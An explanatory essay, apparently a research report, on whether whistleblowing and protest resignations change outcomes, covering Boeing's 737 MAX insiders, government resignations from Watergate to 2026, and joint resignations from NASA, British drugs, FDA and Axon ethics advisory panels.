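Stopping the line would have been very expensive. Boeing made an estimated $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, or $624 million to $780 million a month at a rate of 52 aircraft. Pierson was asking managers to give up some of that to avoid a risk he could not quantify. Muilenburg later told Congress that Boeing had added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns, but conceded that it had not slowed production. Design engineers faced a similar obstacle, because any change that might require simulator training threatened one of the MAX's main selling points.

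The next safeguard was FAA oversight, which the agency weakened by delegating certification work to Boeing employees known as authorised representatives. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In early 2021 the FAA's Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical managers to oversee about 1,500 of these employees, or one for every 60.

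An insider who went straight to the government could not count on a useful response either. In an FAA survey, 49% of the safety staff who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns. Pierson and his lawyers sent seven letters to the FAA, the Transportation Department and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The NTSB interviewed him about the Ethiopian crash, then told him his concerns fell outside its investigations. The FAA treated his first letter as a hotline report.

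That changed after Pierson testified to the House committee on 11 December 2019, when members of both parties pressed the head of the FAA to act. The agency interviewed him for three hours and spoke to more than a dozen employees at Renton. These interviews are the clearest effect of his testimony, although he complained in August 2020 that the FAA had still not contacted the witness at the top of his list.

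### What the crashes changed and what testimony changed

Boeing fixed the aircraft because of the crashes. Accident investigators identified the role of MCAS without help from Pierson or Ewbank. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. It also halted the production line that month, 18 months after Pierson had asked it to, but it did so because it had about 400 undelivered jets in storage.

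Testimony had more influence on the law. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. The FAA may not delegate work on safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also extended federal whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

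The Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff credit Ewbank, Pierson, Bickeboeller and two FAA engineers with information that shaped the legislation. The staff wrote this under Senator Maria Cantwell, who had led work on the act and had good reason to be generous to her witnesses. Ewbank's letter seems to have played a smaller role, since Cantwell's office learned of it just before a hearing in June 2020 and senators proposed tighter controls on delegation that same week. But his complaint had been public since the previous October and may have influenced them earlier. Congress would almost certainly have acted after 346 deaths even without the witnesses, who probably had more influence on particular clauses, especially the one on whistleblowers.

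Ewbank's technical argument later had a more specific result. He had pointed out that 737 pilots could not silence a false overspeed warning, and that one had sounded through the last minutes of the Ethiopian flight. In December 2022, Congress required Boeing to add another check on the MAX's angle of attack and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. European regulators had been pressing for similar changes, so Ewbank deserves only part of the credit.

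The FAA missed several deadlines for carrying out the 2020 act. When it investigated Boeing's authorised representatives in 2021, 35% of respondents still reported concerns about undue influence.

### The door plug and the criminal case

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 after it took off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Renton had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place, and that nobody had recorded its removal. In 2018 Pierson had warned of incomplete paperwork, work done out of sequence and poor communication between shifts at the same factory. The blowout fits his warning far better than either crash does, although Boeing built this jet five years later. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month only after the blowout, a weaker measure than the one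 Pierson had asked Boeing to take in 2018.

The following month, an expert panel required by the 2020 act reported on Boeing's safety culture. It found that senior managers were disconnected from the rest of the company and that some employees doubted they could report problems without retaliation. Insiders' testimony and the victims' families had both helped to bring these issues before Congress. One panel member, Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the Ethiopian crash, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*.

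Pierson and Ewbank had less influence on the criminal case, although federal investigators interviewed both. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, then agreed to defer prosecution in a settlement worth $2.5 billion. The charge concerned what Boeing's technical pilots had told the FAA about MCAS, not conditions at Renton or the rejection of synthetic airspeed. In May 2024, four months after the door-plug blowout, prosecutors said that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the charge in return for about $1.1 billion in penalties, compensation and safety spending. The judge dismissed the case that November over the objections of many of the victims' families, who challenged the dismissal in an appeals court.

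## Do policies change when government officials resign over them?

Policies rarely change soon after officials resign over them, and when they do, the resignation is usually one cause alongside a larger one. The apparent exception is October 1973, when President Nixon gave way within three days after Attorney General Elliot Richardson and his deputy left the Justice Department. Weisband and Franck's *Resignation in Protest* (1975) described how unusual such exits were in American government.

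### How often officials speak out, and what it costs them

Weisband and Franck surveyed senior American officials who had resigned since 1900 and compared them with British ministers. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official made "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable" criticism between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports that 8.7% of the Americans protested by this test, against 53.8% of the British. These percentages are consistent with 34 of 389 Americans and 42 of 78 Britons. The true American rate was probably lower still, because the two-year window includes people who left for other reasons and spoke out later.

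Among American protesters, 3% ever regained a post as senior as the one they had left, compared with 20% of those who resigned quietly. In Britain, 45.2% of protesters did, compared with 41.7% of those who resigned quietly. Speaking out therefore removed most of an American's chance of returning to a post that senior, but did not measurably reduce a British minister's. The American figure is unreliable because it represents one person out of 34, but American protesters were also less likely to return to government in any role (11.8%, compared with 35.8% of those who resigned quietly).

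Weisband and Franck attributed the gap mainly to whether ministers sit in the legislature. A British minister is normally a member of Parliament and remains one after resigning, with a salary, a platform and colleagues who may want him back. Geoffrey Howe resigned as deputy prime minister over Europe on 1 November 1990 and gave his reasons to the House of Commons on the 13th. Margaret Thatcher announced her resignation on the 22nd. The American constitution bars members of Congress from holding executive office, so a cabinet secretary who resigns loses job, platform and access on the same day.

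Weisband and Franck therefore proposed a constitutional amendment to fill the cabinet with members of Congress who would keep their seats. Shapiro thought this would backfire. A secretary of agriculture from a farming state might have to restrict grain exports just before asking farmers there for their votes, and a president could trade cabinet posts for votes in Congress. He also doubted that anyone could tell from the figures why people failed to return. Some protesters may not have wanted to, and others may have seen their party lose power. Those are fair doubts about the size of the penalty, but they do not obviously apply more to protesters than to people who resigned quietly.

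Even in Britain, only ministers have this freedom. The diplomat Alexandra Hall Hall (2021), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, describes resigning in December 2019 because she felt her government was making her tell half-truths about Brexit. The letter confirming her departure included a reminder that the Official Secrets Act still bound her. Ministers who use their freedom do not always achieve much either. The Institute for Government's *Absent resignations* reports on an event about great political resigners, where much of the talk was about how little resignations achieve.

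### Seven disputes compared

| Dispute | Objection | How public the exit was | What happened to the policy | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, 1970 | Invasion by American ground troops | Two White House aides left quietly; a consultant gave his reasons to the press | The troops left on Nixon's schedule; the bombing went on | Two months for the troops, three years for the bombing |
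| Saturday Night Massacre, 1973 | Order to fire the Watergate prosecutor | National news the same evening | The prosecutor lost his job, but Nixon gave up the tapes and accepted a new prosecutor | Three days for the tapes, 12 for the prosecutor |
| Cyrus Vance, 1980 | Military raid to free American hostages in Iran | Secret until the raid was over, then public | The raid went ahead and failed; negotiators later freed the hostages | Nine months |
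| Bosnia, 1992–93 | Refusal to use force against the Bosnian Serbs | Four diplomats and analysts published their reasons | NATO bombed Serb forces and the war ended | Three years from the first exit, two from the last |
| US welfare reform, 1996 | Law ending guaranteed federal aid to poor families | Three senior health-department officials left openly | The law stayed; Congress restored some benefits to immigrants in 1997 | No reversal in 30 years |
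| Iraq, 2003 | The invasion, or its legality | Speech in Parliament; public letters; one letter that stayed secret for two years | The invasion went ahead | No reversal; a full British inquiry reported 13 years later |
| Gaza, from 2023 | American arms for Israel | More than a dozen officials left, most with public statements | Supplies continued, apart from a pause in one shipment of heavy bombs | Seven months for the pause |

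Nixon's retreat in 1973 is the only quick reversal in the table, and it needed much more than two resignations.

### October 1973, step by step

In May 1973 senators would not confirm Richardson as attorney general until he agreed to appoint an independent prosecutor for Watergate, the scandal that began with a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices. Richardson promised the Senate Judiciary Committee not to fire the prosecutor without cause, and he appointed Archibald Cox. In July a former White House aide told another Senate committee that Nixon secretly taped his conversations. Cox subpoenaed nine of the tapes, Judge John Sirica ordered Nixon to produce them, and on 12 October an appeals court upheld the order.

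Nixon offered written summaries instead, which an elderly senator, John Stennis, would check against the recordings. In return, Cox was to ask for no more tapes. Richardson spent that week trying to get Cox to accept a compromise, although Shapiro points out that the proposals would have greatly limited the search for evidence. Cox refused, and explained why at a televised press conference on the afternoon of Saturday 20 October.

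Nixon then ordered Richardson to fire him. Richardson refused and resigned, on the fairly narrow ground that he had given the Senate his word. The order passed to his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, told Ruckelshaus that he had an order from his commander in chief. William Watts, a White House official who quit rather than keep working on the invasion of Cambodia, recalled in CovertAction Magazine that Haig had told him the same thing three years earlier. Ruckelshaus refused too and offered his resignation, but the White House said that it had dismissed him, and The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017) also says he was fired.

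Robert Bork, the solicitor general, who normally argued the government's cases before the Supreme Court, was next in line. He also opposed firing Cox and considered resigning. But he had made no promise to the Senate, and he later testified that a third resignation would have set off others and crippled the department. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both told him that if he did fire Cox, he should stay on afterwards. Bork signed the letter firing Cox that evening. The immediate effect of the two refusals was to delay the firing by a few hours.

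The White House announced that it had abolished Cox's office, and FBI agents sealed the rooms. Television networks interrupted their programmes to report the news. Hundreds of thousands of telegrams reached Washington over the following days, and an NBC poll found for the first time that more Americans supported impeaching Nixon than opposed it, by 44% to 43%. On Tuesday, members of the House of Representatives introduced impeachment resolutions. That afternoon Nixon's lawyer told Judge Sirica that the president would hand over the tapes.

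On 1 November Bork appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski. Jaworski had better protection than Cox because Nixon had to accept that he could not remove him without the support of congressional leaders. Later that month a federal judge ruled that firing Cox had been illegal. Jaworski later demanded 64 more recordings, and in July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to surrender them. In one, Nixon approved a plan to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI. He resigned on 9 August.

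If any one of the outside institutions had been missing, the matter would probably have ended that Saturday night. The Senate had required the promise that gave Richardson a clear reason to refuse. The courts had already ordered Nixon to produce particular tapes, so he had something specific to concede. Reporters told the public about Cox's explanation and the resignations within hours. The House, which the opposition Democrats controlled, could threaten Nixon with removal.

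The resignations explain much of the speed, but not all of it. Cox's dismissal would have caused an uproar even if Richardson had carried it out, but Nixon could have presented it as a quarrel with a Harvard professor who had served under President Kennedy. He could hardly say the same of two Republicans he had chosen himself. The resignations did not stop the dismissal, but Nixon then largely reversed course. Congress also changed the rules in 1978 by creating independent counsels appointed by judges, though it let that law lapse in 1999.

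Shapiro thinks that Weisband and Franck overlooked Bork, who kept Cox's staff at work and appointed a successor under workable rules. Shapiro has a point, because if everyone with authority over the investigation had resigned, Nixon might have found someone willing to close it down for good. But Bork could rebuild the office only because the uproar over Cox's firing had left Nixon little choice.

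### Why the other resigners achieved less

In April 1970 Anthony Lake and Roger Morris, two aides to the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, resigned as American troops were about to enter Cambodia. The State Department's *The NSC System* preserves a long letter that they drafted but never sent. In the short letter they did send, they mentioned only "grave reservations" and growing alienation. Morton Halperin, a consultant who left a few days later, told reporters that the invasion was "an enormous mistake", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Kissinger Aide Resigns in Protest To Recent 'Invasion' of Cambodia*. By then students were on strike, and National Guardsmen had shot four dead at Kent State University. On 8 May Nixon promised that all the American troops would be out of Cambodia by the end of June. The three resignations can't have added much to the pressure on him.

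Officials who resigned in protest normally kept quiet at the time. A member of President Johnson's staff who left quietly over Vietnam recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *Memoirs From a Veteran of the Foreign Policy Wars* (1993) that dissenters usually exchanged friendly letters with the president, which preserved their chance of returning to government. Lake did return, as President Clinton's national security adviser, and held that post when three officials resigned over Bosnia in August 1993.

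Serb forces in Bosnia were driving out and killing Muslims while the United States declined to use force. George Kenney, the acting head of the State Department's Yugoslavia desk, was the first official to resign over the US policy, in August 1992, under President George H. W. Bush. In *See no evil, make no policy*, Kenney admitted that he had written the official statements he was now calling hypocritical. The Independent reported that the acting secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, rejected the criticism and warned of another Vietnam. Bill Clinton took office in January 1993 promising to do more. In April, a dozen diplomats sent the new secretary of state, Warren Christopher, a message through the Dissent Channel, the department's protected route for objections. Christopher met with them but did not change the policy.

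Three more people resigned that August. Marshall Harris, who ran the Bosnia desk, wrote that the administration's new commitment to air strikes was too little, too late, according to Pringle. Jon Western, an intelligence analyst, left the next day. Stephen Walker, of the Croatia desk, stayed another two weeks. On 20 August a superior told him that Washington would press the Bosnian Muslims to sign a partition plan drafted by Serbia's president, and he handed in his letter the following Monday. The diplomat Steve Walker, who is no relation, says the deciding factor was the loss of any influence, because senior officials suspected his office of leaking and had shut it out.

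Their superiors already knew about their objections. Harris says in Library of Congress' *Interview with Marshall Freeman Harris* that almost everyone at the working level disagreed with the policy and said so openly, and that nobody pressed them to change their minds. The only people left to persuade were outside the administration. Harris and Stephen Walker went on to lobby Congress, and in the summer of 1995 both chambers voted to let the Bosnians buy arms. The votes put pressure on Clinton, but Serb forces had just murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, which probably mattered far more. NATO began a bombing campaign at the end of August, and a peace agreement followed at Dayton, Ohio. Silva writes in *Idealism, Diplomacy and Power* that Lake played a pivotal role in the agreement. Lake, who had once left government quietly and later returned, therefore had more to do with ending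 the war than the four officials who resigned publicly, though he also had a much more powerful job.

Cyrus Vance was Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, but even his resignation did not change policy. He told Carter before the hostage rescue raid of April 1980 that he would resign whether or not it succeeded, and he kept this secret so as not to endanger the mission. The raid failed, and eight servicemen died. His secrecy was honourable, but it prevented his resignation from influencing the decision he objected to. The three welfare officials who resigned in 1996, among them Peter Edelman, did so after Clinton had signed the bill, and reversing it would have taken another act of Congress.

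Robin Cook's resignation over Iraq shows the British system working at close to its best. Cook, a former foreign secretary who was still in the cabinet, resigned on 17 March 2003 and told the House of Commons why that evening. The next day 139 members of his own party voted for an amendment saying that the case for war was unproven. The government still won, because the opposition Conservatives supported the war, and the invasion began two days later.

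Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, resigned the same week because she believed the war was unlawful without a second United Nations resolution. She had no seat in Parliament, and her letter became public only in 2005, after a freedom of information request. The letter showed that her office's lawyers had consistently given the same advice, and it helped force the government to publish the attorney general's full opinion. Carne Ross, Britain's former Iraq expert at the United Nations, gave secret evidence to an official inquiry in 2004 and then resigned. The Foreign Office offered him psychiatric counselling and warned that it would prosecute him if he spoke publicly about his work. Hall Hall writes that his evidence strengthened calls for a fuller inquiry when it became public. Both officials' disclosures told outsiders a great deal, but they came years too late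 to affect the invasion.

Three American diplomats resigned publicly over the Iraq war. One of them, Ann Wright, was deputy head of the embassy in Mongolia and felt unable to defend the war to her hosts. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, sent her a gracious message. Eric Rubin, a senior diplomat who signed the 1993 dissent over Bosnia and felt he had received a fair hearing, told Hall Hall that the diplomats who resigned over Iraq "had no impact on the rush to war". He expects a diplomat who resigns to make news for a day and perhaps be invited to write an opinion piece.

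Josh Paul, who had worked on arms transfers at the State Department, was the first official to resign over Gaza, in October 2023. Stacy Gilbert resigned the following May and disputed a report in which the administration had told Congress that Israel was not blocking humanitarian aid. She had worked on the subject and her claim was specific, so Congress could check it. But majorities in both parties still supported arming Israel.

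### Threats, and the case for staying

The table omits some of the clearest successes because nobody resigned. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, the FBI director, Robert Mueller, and several colleagues prepared to quit over a secret surveillance programme that the Justice Department considered partly unlawful. President George W. Bush agreed to change the programme. In January 2021 the department's leaders told President Trump that they would resign together if he installed an acting attorney general willing to promote false claims of election fraud, and he dropped the plan.

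The law professor Kathleen Clark argues in *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (2021) that joint action is most powerful when senior officials threaten to resign together. A president can avoid the damage by giving way to the threat, but has little reason to change course once they have left. Such a threat also requires enough powerful people to agree. Miles Taylor, a homeland security official in Trump's first term, told Hall Hall that he spent six months trying to arrange a joint resignation by cabinet-level officials, but that they all "chickened out". Several cabinet members resigned after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but Taylor thought they were trying to save their reputations. With two weeks of the term left, they gave up so little that their resignations were weak evidence of conviction.

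Others have done better by staying. Matt Waxman began advising the Defense Department on prisoners in 2004 and thought their treatment was morally and legally wrong. He stayed because the issue was still being debated in the administration, Congress and the courts. Congress set minimum standards of treatment in 2005, and the Supreme Court ruled the next year that part of the Geneva Conventions applied. It is hard to tell how much Waxman contributed to these changes. Hall Hall had a smaller success that was more clearly her own. After she formally complained in September 2019 that the government's talking points on Brexit broke the civil service code, the Foreign Office gave a career official the final say over them. Ministers kept using the old lines, and she resigned in December.

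### The resignations of 2025 and 2026

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) is a watchdog group that has repeatedly taken Trump to court. CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest* counts 72 officials who had publicly resigned since the start of his second term. According to Common Dreams, the tally covers the first eight months. It includes only officials who resigned after being asked to do something they believed was illegal or contrary to their oath of office. CREWAused resignation letters, news reports and other public information.

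The rule depends on what officials believed, and CREW did not test whether the orders were unlawful. CREW is also openly hostile to the administration and finds "chilling authoritarian characteristics" in how it treats dissent. Some of the resignations fit the rule only loosely. Twenty-one people from the government's digital service, nearly a third of the total if CREW counted them all, signed one letter that complained of dismissals and questions about political loyalty as well as the mishandling of data.

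The count also misses people who explained their resignations late. Richard Barker stepped down as a federal prosecutor in Washington state in July 2025. He did not say until March 2026 that he had left because he could not support a conspiracy charge against protesters, according to *The Would-Be Pawns Sacrificing Their Own Civil Service Jobs* (2026), a running list by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project.

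CREW calls this level of protest "without known precedent". Clark found more than a hundred principled resignations in Trump's first term, so the total was not a record, but the pace was much faster, at about nine a month compared with two in that term. Earlier precedents are harder to rule out. A retired official quoted by Hall Hall says that hundreds of diplomats resigned during the Vietnam War, though he does not say how many did so publicly.

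The best-documented episode is the corruption case against New York mayor Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, the acting chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, was the first to resign, in February 2025, rather than drop the charges. CREW reports that at least six other prosecutors followed. Officials then told the Justice Department's anti-corruption section to find lawyers who would sign the motion to dismiss, with an implied offer of promotion, and one came forward. Ryan Crosswell, a member of the section who had not worked on the case, quit without another job or health insurance.

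As in 1973, the government found someone to carry out the order. But the motion had to go before a judge, Dale Ho, and Sassoon had written a detailed letter saying that Adams's lawyers had offered what amounted to a trade, in which the mayor would help with immigration enforcement if the charges were dropped. Adams's side denied it. The department wanted to keep the option of charging him again later. In April Ho ruled that he could not force the government to prosecute, but he dismissed the case permanently and wrote that everything about it "smacks of a bargain". Adams escaped trial, which the prosecutors had resigned to prevent, but the administration could no longer pressure him by threatening to revive the charges. Ho might have ruled the same way without the resignations, but he would have known much less about why the department made the request.

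In August 2025 the administration fired Susan Monarez, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), after a conflict over vaccines with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Four senior officials resigned that week. Demetre Daskalakis, who ran the centre for immunisation, said that he no longer thought the agency could present science free of ideology. Debra Houry, the chief medical officer, testified alongside Monarez to a Senate committee in September. Kennedy kept his post, and in January 2026 the CDC shortened the list of vaccines that it recommends for every child. The departures may have had more effect outside Washington. Within a week three west-coast states announced an alliance to issue vaccine advice of their own, though Monarez's dismissal would have given them reason enough. (The outside experts who advise the agency on vaccines are a separate story.)

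Two groups of lawyers left the Justice Department in January 2026 after an immigration agent shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and accounts often confuse the two. At least six leaders of the Washington unit that investigates police killings resigned when their superiors decided not to investigate the agent. In Minnesota, six prosecutors left after pressure to investigate Good's widow. One of them, Joseph Thompson, had been running a huge fraud inquiry that the administration considered a priority. Four of the Minnesota prosecutors declined to discuss their reasons, which the press learned from other people. By early February, another eight lawyers had left the Minnesota office or said they would.

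None of this led to an investigation of the agent. Later in January, federal agents killed a second person in the city, Alex Pretti, and the department opened a civil rights inquiry into that death. The protests and the video of the shooting are more likely to have prompted that inquiry than the resignations.

### Does anyone still respond?

A January 2026 post on Marginal Revolution advises officials to stay, demand orders in writing, ask inspectors general to review them and slow things down by lawful means. It argues that a resignation is less likely to prompt others to act than it was in 1973, when the opposition controlled Congress, judges had already ruled against the president, and members of his own party were willing to break with him. In 2025 Trump's party held both chambers, and a resigning official could expect the administration to welcome the vacancy.

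This advice also relies on having someone independent to report to, and Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in the first week of his second term. A prosecutor who demands a written order and refuses to follow it may also not remain a prosecutor for long. The suspended members of the Adams team resigned that April, saying that the department wanted them to admit wrongdoing before they could return.

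The Adams case is the best evidence, contrary to the post, that some bodies that receive such protests still work. A judge with life tenure had a motion before him, and Sassoon's letter bore directly on his decision. A former official can offer a court much less when no case is pending. Pike claims more modestly, in *When diplomats rebel*, that resignations by professionals signal serious trouble ahead even when most of the public barely notices. That may be true, but a warning still has to reach someone with the power to act on it.

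On 17 March 2026, less than three weeks after the war with Iran began, Joe Kent resigned as director of the National Counterterrorism Center, saying that he "cannot in good conscience" support the war (WDOV, *Director Of The National Counterterrorism Center Resigns Over War With Iran*, 2026). He was a Republican and a Trump appointee, so nobody could dismiss him as a holdover from the other party. In June the Senate joined the House in voting to end the war, the first time both chambers had done so (Murray, *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*, 2026).

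So a Republican Congress could still rebuke a Republican president, but there is no good evidence that Kent's resignation caused the rebuke, and three months of war had given members plenty of other reasons. The dispute continued afterward. In September two Iowa Republicans in close races were among those voting to halt the war, according to Associated Press' *Iowa Republicans in battleground House races vote to halt the Iran war* (2026). On 30 November Kent was still urging Trump to get rid of his national security advisers, this time in a post on X, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump official claims president is being misled by his own team* (2026).

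## What happens when scientific advisers resign together?

When scientific advisers resign together, the institution they advised normally keeps its decision and appoints new advisers. Joint resignations have achieved more where the institution needed a panel's approval, or where someone else with power over the outcome also had doubts. They can also backfire, because the official the advisers are protesting often chooses their successors.

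### What advisers can withdraw

Advisers are mostly professors, doctors and retired officials who serve part-time for little or no pay. David Parnas kept his university post when he left the Pentagon's missile-defence panel, and most of the advisers described below also had careers elsewhere. When advisers resign, the organisation they advise loses very little labour. The advisers also lose little income, so their resignations are weaker evidence of conviction than an engineer's decision to quit her only job.

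When scientific advisers resign together, the institution mainly loses their endorsement. Suppose a valve company has an outside safety panel of seven professors. Few customers read the panel's advice, but knowing that the panel exists reassures them. If one professor resigns, the company can call her difficult, but that explanation is much harder to believe if all seven resign, and the company can then no longer mention the panel in its brochures. However, the seven will have talked to one another first, so their joint departure is weaker evidence than if they had each reached the same view independently.

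Advisers also give up access when they resign. Nine people left the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, in June 2022. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the board had given them "an unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were thinking of making. They had used that knowledge to warn legislators and the public about products that did not yet exist.

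### NASA's safety panel, 2003

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 to give NASA independent advice. In September 2003, a month after the Columbia accident inquiry published its report, all nine members and two consultants resigned. According to FlightGlobal, the inquiry and members of Congress had criticised the panel's lack of influence.

The panel made no specific demand. Its chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that the resignations would give NASA and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel", according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003). But a press report collected by NASA Watch says that Art Zygielbaum resigned in frustration and accused NASA of neglecting safety flaws on the space station, as it had ignored the problems that led to the loss of Columbia. The resignations were therefore partly a protest and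 partly an acceptance of blame, and the members may not have agreed on which mattered more.

NASA had helped weaken the panel. Some time before the accident, the panel warned that the shuttles would face safety problems without a larger budget. NASA then removed five of its nine members and two consultants, according to a New York Times report summarised by Dawn. Some of those removed thought the agency wanted to suppress their criticism, while NASA said it was making room for younger and more skilled members. Bernard Kauderer, a retired admiral, quit the panel over the removals, but NASA did not reinstate his colleagues.

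The joint resignation had a quicker result. In November NASA (2003) appointed nine new members under a new charter. The panel would report quarterly instead of annually, and its members would serve staggered two-year terms, for at most six years. None of the nine had been a NASA employee or contractor. The new rules were a real change, but NASA had already begun to revise the panel's role because of the inquiry. The resignations probably saved NASA some time and spared it from having to dismiss anyone. NASA also kept some of the old panel's expertise, since two of the members who resigned stayed on the task force checking its preparations to fly again, according to Aviation Week's *Two NASA Safety Panel Members Who Resigned Still Advise on Shuttle*.

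### David Nutt and Britain's drugs council, 2009–2011

The British government had more to fear from a walkout, because the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 required ministers to consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before changing a drug's legal status. On 30 October 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed the council's chairman, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt. Nutt had said in a lecture that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). He had also said that cannabis and ecstasy were less dangerous than alcohol. The government had recently rejected the council's advice on how to classify both drugs.

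Two members of the government's drugs council, the chemist Les King and the pharmacist Marion Walker, resigned within days of David Nutt's sacking. King wanted the council to become truly independent of politicians, according to The Times' *Scientists Quit Government Drugs Body Over David Nutt Sacking* (2009). The other 28 members arranged to meet on 10 November to decide whether to take further action, and the government ordered an inquiry into how the council should work (Corbyn, *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*, 2009).

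The threat of a larger walkout seems to have achieved more than the resignations. Johnson met the council and assured it that he would talk to its members before rejecting their advice in future, and the science minister, Lord Drayson, said that the government would accept a set of principles on scientific advice, according to The Times. Three more members still resigned, among them Simon Campbell, a former head of drug discovery at Pfizer, but most of the council stayed.

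The first draft of the principles annoyed scientists further, because it called for ministers and advisers to work towards a shared position. BMJ's *Scientists protest against proposals on advisory group membership* pointed out that advisers are not government employees. The government dropped that request from the final version, published in March 2010. Advisers could now publish their research and discuss their advice in public, even when it conflicted with policy, and ministers had to explain publicly why they rejected advice. But the principles also required both sides not to undermine mutual trust, so ministers could still object to an outspoken adviser. Nutt told the Science Media Centre that, if he read the principles correctly, they would allow the remarks he had lost his post over, and he asked the government to confirm this. He did not get the post back, and the government did not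 reverse its decisions on cannabis or ecstasy.

Two more members left within days of the principles' publication, bringing the total to seven. Polly Taylor, a vet, said advisers should not shape their advice to please ministers or the press. Eric Carlin thought political and media pressure had rushed the council into recommending a ban on mephedrone, a stimulant that was then legal.

Taylor's departure also left the council without a vet, which raised a legal problem. The 1971 Act required the council to cover six fields: medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, pharmacy, the pharmaceutical industry and chemistry. Critics asked whether the council could lawfully advise on mephedrone without a vet. Ministers banned the drug anyway. In 2011 Parliament removed the list from the Act, so one specialist's resignation can no longer put the council's legal standing in doubt. The government said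 it wanted more flexibility in choosing members.

The rule changes that followed the affair gave advisers a written right to disagree in public, but took away some of the power that their resignations had briefly given them. In 2010 Nutt set up an independent committee on drugs, and several of the advisers who had resigned joined it. The committee published assessments of the kind that had got him dismissed.

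### The FDA and Aduhelm, 2021

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may consult outside experts before approving a drug, but does not have to follow their advice. In November 2020 it asked a committee about Aduhelm, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. One of the two main trials suggested that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, but the other showed no benefit. Ten of the 11 members who voted opposed approval and one was uncertain, according to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer's drug approval*.

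The FDA approved the drug on 7 June 2021 on different grounds. Aduhelm clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the agency judged this reasonably likely to help them. Three members of the committee resigned that week. Joel Perlmutter objected that the FDA had not consulted the committee again. David Knopman had not taken part in the vote because he had already criticised the trial results in public. He did not "wish to be part of a sham process", KFF Health News reported in *Another FDA Adviser Resigns In Wake Of Alzheimer's Drug Approval Decision*.

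Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history" (Fierce Biotech's *Harvard's Kesselheim quits AdComm over FDA's Aduhelm approval*). His most useful criticism was procedural. According to BNN Bloomberg, he wrote that the November meeting had "specifically excluded" the question of whether lowering amyloid was enough to justify approval. The FDA had relied on an argument it had not let its advisers discuss. Kesselheim wanted the agency to reassess how it made decisions.

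The three were a third of the committee's members from outside government. The FDA acknowledged the controversy but kept the approval, saying the benefits outweighed the risks. A month later it narrowed the recommended use to patients with mild disease.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, had more effect. Most people with Alzheimer's disease are over 65, and Biogen had priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. In April 2022 Medicare's administrators decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen closed most of its sales operation for Aduhelm within weeks and gave up the drug in 2024, saying it wanted to concentrate on newer treatments.

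The resignations contributed only a little to this. Medicare's staff reviewed the trials themselves, and the committee's lopsided vote had been public for seven months before anyone resigned. Some large hospitals had refused to give the drug, and European regulators had rejected it. But three named specialists had put the dispute in national newspapers within days of the approval, which made Medicare's unpopular decision easier to defend.

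The FDA's own conduct changed less. It gave the next drug of this type, Leqembi, accelerated approval in January 2023 without asking the committee, but consulted it before granting full approval that July. All six members who voted agreed that the trial showed a benefit. In December 2022, a congressional investigation reported serious irregularities in how the FDA had worked with Biogen on Aduhelm. The same month, Congress let the FDA require companies to begin a confirming trial before they receive accelerated approval. The wider dispute over Aduhelm is a more likely cause of that law than the resignations.

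### Axon and the Taser drones, 2022

Axon's board had no legal powers, but it had influenced the company for several years. Its work led Axon to keep facial recognition off its body cameras, and the company withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of Taser-equipped drones, which police would have used only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun.

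On 2 June, nine days after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to wait inside schools and other public places, under constant camera surveillance. This plan was much larger than the trial the ethics board had voted on. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, said he had "begged" Smith to consult it before going public, as company rules required (The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023)). Nine of the twelve members resigned. Only eight had opposed the trial, so at least one member who had voted for it also resigned. This fits the members' explanation that they left partly because Axon had bypassed them.

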